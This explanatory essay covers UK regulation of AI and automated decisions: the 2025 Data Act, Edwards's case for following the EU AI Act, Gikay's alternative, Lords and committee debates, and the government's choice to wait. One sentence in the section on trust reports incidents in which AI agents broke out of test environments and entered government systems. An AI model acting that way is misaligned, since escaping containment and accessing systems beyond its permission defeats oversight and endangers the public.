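Labour revived the DPDI Bill's approach to automated decisions. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D and defined a solely automated decision in the same words as the bill. It also kept the bill's general permission for such decisions, the tighter rule for special category data and ministers' power to say what counts as meaningful human involvement. It dropped the bill's plan to scale back impact assessments, the part of the GDPR in which Edwards and Veale had placed some hope.

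The arguments over the previous bill continued under Labour's. Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* complained that the new bill "rehashes many of the provisions" of its predecessor. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that companies would no longer have to show why they could automate a decision, and individuals would instead have to enforce their rights, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. In the loan example, a lender no longer breaks the law by automating without good reason, and the applicant has to contest her refusal.

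The trade body techUK supported the reforms in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, describing them as a risk-based approach that would let organisations automate more widely, particularly where the risk was low. That description fits trivial uses less well than it may seem, because the old Article 22 never restricted decisions without significant effects. The Act also bases its main distinction on the type of data, so the looser rule applies to a mortgage refusal based only on financial data, even though the refusal is serious for the applicant.

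DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* report that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, under regulations that ministers had made a week earlier. The articles do not apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 still governs an automated loan refusal from January 2026.

On 31 March 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on new guidance, which Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, described as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". How many decisions the safeguards cover will depend largely on how the regulator interprets "meaningful" human involvement. A lender could avoid them by employing someone to approve the software's results if a quick glance at a score is enough. Requiring the reviewer to understand the score and be free to reject it would mean that more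 decisions count as solely automated and more people can contest them.

In 2026 the government issued a call for evidence to look again at how data rules affect AI. The Law Commission is separately examining whether automated decisions by public bodies need new legislation, a project reported in Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* (September 2025). Edwards, Williams and Binns wrote their 2021 briefing paper to help the Commission decide whether to take up the subject.

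## The case for binding AI rules in the UK

Lilian Edwards was frustrated that the UK did not align with the EU AI Act when the EU finalised it. In an October 2025 interview with the Solicitors Journal, she gave largely commercial reasons for her frustration, though by then she had begun to think that staying out might turn out well for the UK.

### The argument for alignment

Edwards said that the UK is not a major AI market and that American firms usually buy its successful AI companies. British firms, she said, are good at deploying systems that others have built. Any firm that sells AI into the EU has to comply with the AI Act anyway, so she saw little reason for Britain not to harmonise its rules with the EU's.

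She is largely right about who builds the most powerful systems. Firms based in the US and China develop most of them, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. But the MPs also point to a fast-growing group of British start-ups, and think the UK could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of testing and checking other people's systems.

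It is harder to argue from this for alignment with the EU Act, because the more British firms merely use AI, the fewer sell it to Europe. Edwards mentioned a friend who runs a property law firm in Glasgow and was excited about using ChatGPT to check land titles. She warned him to supervise it properly. If his firm works only for Scottish clients, the EU Act doesn't apply to it, so it has no second set of rules for alignment to remove. A British copy of the Act wouldn't burden the firm much either, since checking titles for a solicitor is probably not a high-risk use.

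The trade argument for copying the EU Act works for a company that sells screening software in both Britain and France, because it could build to one standard. But a recruiter that screens candidates only for British employers would take on new duties, since the Act treats hiring as high-risk, without gaining any customers in Europe. The case for binding that recruiter has to rest on protecting the candidates it rejects.

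### Certainty and trust

Edwards rejects the idea that regulation stifles innovation. She said that large companies like certainty, and recalled a senior Google lawyer who didn't want to learn 27 different copyright laws. The lawyer did not care what Europe's rules were, and said "we just want them the same everywhere".

This is one lawyer's remark about copyright, and a company that wants uniform rules may also want them to be weak. Edwards noted that industry bodies were trying to pause or weaken the AI Act. Small firms may also disagree. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces from Hansard, a Conservative peer argued that red tape favours established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". He and Edwards could both be right, since a rule that suits Google can still be expensive for a company of ten people.

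She also argues that markets depend on trust. Nobody would buy cars that regularly burst into flames, she said, and regulation gives buyers confidence that their cars won't. If people think AI harms children or constantly lies, they will avoid it. The business committee made much the same argument in November 2026, writing that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. In some of these incidents, AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

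Some evidence suggests that the public wants regulation. One peer told the Lords that, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% of people support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But people who want a regulator may still use AI without one.

It is also still hard to tell whether the EU's rules for high-risk AI build customers' trust or put companies off, because none of them will apply before December 2027. Edwards expected them to apply from about August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

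### Why staying out might prove "lucky"

EU rules often spread because companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to run a separate version of their business for Europe. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Edwards said it had worked for the GDPR but now faced a "Mar-a-Lago effect", as Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others pushed back against EU regulation. She thought the UK might therefore gain from not having signed up to that regulation, because it could present itself as a friendlier place for American platforms.

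She gave the Conservatives no credit for this. She said they had been desperate not to follow Europe and had wanted a libertarian "new Singapore", although Singapore has a lot of regulation. In her view, they stayed out for political rather than strategic reasons, but the decision might "turn out to be lucky".

The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules partly supports her. If Parliament had copied the Act with its original dates, it would have had to amend the law in 2026 or hold British firms to duties that their European competitors did not yet face. But the EU has only delayed the rules, and British exporters will still have to meet them.

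American policy has also shifted since the interview. Peers said in June 2026 that Trump had just ordered a system for reviewing powerful new models before release, but disagreed about whether companies had to take part. Light regulation may therefore win Britain less favour in Washington than seemed likely in 2025.

Edwards also said that ministers pursuing AI investment were gambling that AI would produce growth, and were prepared to put at risk the creative industries, which currently make far more money than AI. She accused the government of "picking sides" in the dispute over whether developers may train their systems on writers' and musicians' work.

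### Enforcement

Edwards broadly considers the GDPR still fit for purpose, though she said her feelings have varied, and she does not think AI calls for a whole new data protection law. She sees two large problems with the GDPR. One is the transfer of personal data to the US, where surveillance law makes it very difficult to show that the data is adequately protected. The other is timid enforcement, which led her to call the GDPR "toothless".

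Edwards's point about enforcement complicates her case for alignment. If governments enforce one EU law leniently because they want investment, they might do the same with a British version of another. New AI duties would protect people only if a regulator had the staff and political support to enforce them.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a historical example of the same problem (Narayan, 2026). He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

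His main modern example was the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced AI models. The institute partly addresses another of Edwards's complaints, that ministers know too little about technology and so tend to believe what industry tells them. But it is not a regulator and cannot make a company change or withdraw a product.

### Gikay's alternative

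Asress Gikay, who teaches AI and law at Brunel University London, agrees that the current British framework is too weak but does not want the UK to copy the EU. He objects to the way the EU Act sorts systems into risk categories. Brunel's *New study* reports his example of a delivery robot, which poses little danger inside a warehouse and much more on a city street. He argues that the Act would hold it to similar standards in both places.

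He also thinks a fixed list misses dangerous uses. His examples are systems for border control and money-laundering detection, which could discriminate by race or origin. The first example is weak because the Act as adopted lists several border and asylum uses as high-risk. The European Commission can also add uses to the list within the areas it already covers.

Gikay would define high risk by a general principle that regulators and judges could apply to each case. He supports Britain's sector-by-sector approach but says the five principles of the 2023 white paper take flexibility "to the extreme" because regulators have no statutory duty to follow them. Under his proposal, a central authority with strong statutory powers would coordinate enforcement across sectors.

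His proposal would suit the Glasgow law firm and the recruiter better than a law written around trade with Europe, because its rules would depend on what each does with AI. But a firm would find it harder to know in advance whether its system counted as high-risk. Edwards values certainty for business, and a list provides more of it than a principle does, although it classifies some systems badly.

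### The Lords debate of June 2026

In the 2024 King's Speech, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The May 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, which one peer called "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened the debate on 4 June by arguing that there was a case for an AI bill covering all sectors. He said that software was rejecting young people's job applications without their knowledge, and that they would have little redress even if they found out.

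Most of the speakers wanted some kind of legislation. Lord Harper, who had served in the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. His proposal resembles the duty his government had expected to introduce in 2023. Another peer wanted to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise close it overnight. Others wanted a commission to study the moral questions first, as the Warnock committee had done for human embryology in the 1980s.

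The minister replied that AI has so many applications that regulators should deal with most of it at the point of use. She said that each regulator understands the risks and competition in its own sector, and that laws such as the GDPR and the Online Safety Act already cover some uses. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. It was also preparing a bill to let businesses across the economy test new products in regulatory sandboxes.

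Lord Harper and the minister both trust existing regulators, but they differ over whether Parliament should give those regulators a duty to act. The minister also did not really address the gaps between regulators. When a peer asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, she answered that consistency is not always the most important aim.

### The human rights committee's report

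Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, went further in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, with Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham as its special adviser.

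The committee found that British law deals with AI mainly after it is in use. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. Developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

Edwards argued that Britain might as well adopt the EU's rules because it mostly deploys AI. On the committee's account, a country that mostly deploys AI also has an interest in holding developers responsible for their products. A small recruiter can't inspect the model inside the screening software it buys, and probably can't negotiate much of the contract either.

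The committee set out its main proposals in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026):

- **Bans.** Parliament should prohibit uses that are incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on the details.
- **Prior approval.** Some systems with a high risk of violating human rights should need permission before use.
- **Due diligence.** Developers and deployers should have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk.
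- **Transparency.** Organisations should have to disclose when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people.
- **Automated decisions.** The UK GDPR should give stronger protection, and the mere presence of a human should not count as meaningful involvement.
- **A single regulator.** An independent statutory body should monitor AI, take up concerns and punish wrongdoing.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

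Edwards has argued much the same. The committee wants binding duties graded by risk, as in the EU Act, and does not accept that they would prevent growth. It also demands strong sanctions, which fits her complaint about enforcement, and its proposal on human involvement addresses a weakness in Article 22 that she and Michael Veale identified in 2017.

But the committee did not recommend simply adopting the EU's law. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose". Prior approval would be stricter than the EU's usual method, which lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. Edwards mainly wants better enforcement of the GDPR, but the committee also wants to change the British version, only months after the 2025 Act loosened its rules on automated decisions.

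The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply, but had not done so when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. The signatories, who included the heads of Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and Public Law Project, feared that ministers were overlooking human rights. They asked for an AI bill and for Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

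### The government's case for waiting

In early December 2026 the government still had no AI bill before Parliament. It wanted an international agreement on safeguards first, and planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended this position on the BBC on 6 December. He said that no country could legislate alone on frontier models, the most advanced ones, and that Britain might lose access to them if it tried. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

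The institute does depend on goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. The business committee drew the opposite conclusion from this dependence, arguing that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access or ensure that a company acts when the institute considers a model unsafe. It recommended statutory powers to obtain models and halt their deployment, and compulsory reporting of incidents.

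Companies might also be less willing to leave than Reynolds fears. During the Lords debate, a peer with interests in newspaper publishing pointed out that Google had just agreed to give publishers more control over their work, after the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Still, Google loses less by changing a search product for a large existing market than by letting a foreign regulator delay a new model.

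The government has not ruled out legislation altogether. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, ministers were seeking some of the legal powers over foreign developers that Reynolds later warned against.

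His warning applies only to laws on the developers of frontier models. A British law could make recruiters tell applicants that software had screened them, and give them a proper review, without requiring OpenAI or Google to submit a model for testing. The government still holds, as its minister said in June, that existing regulators should handle such uses.
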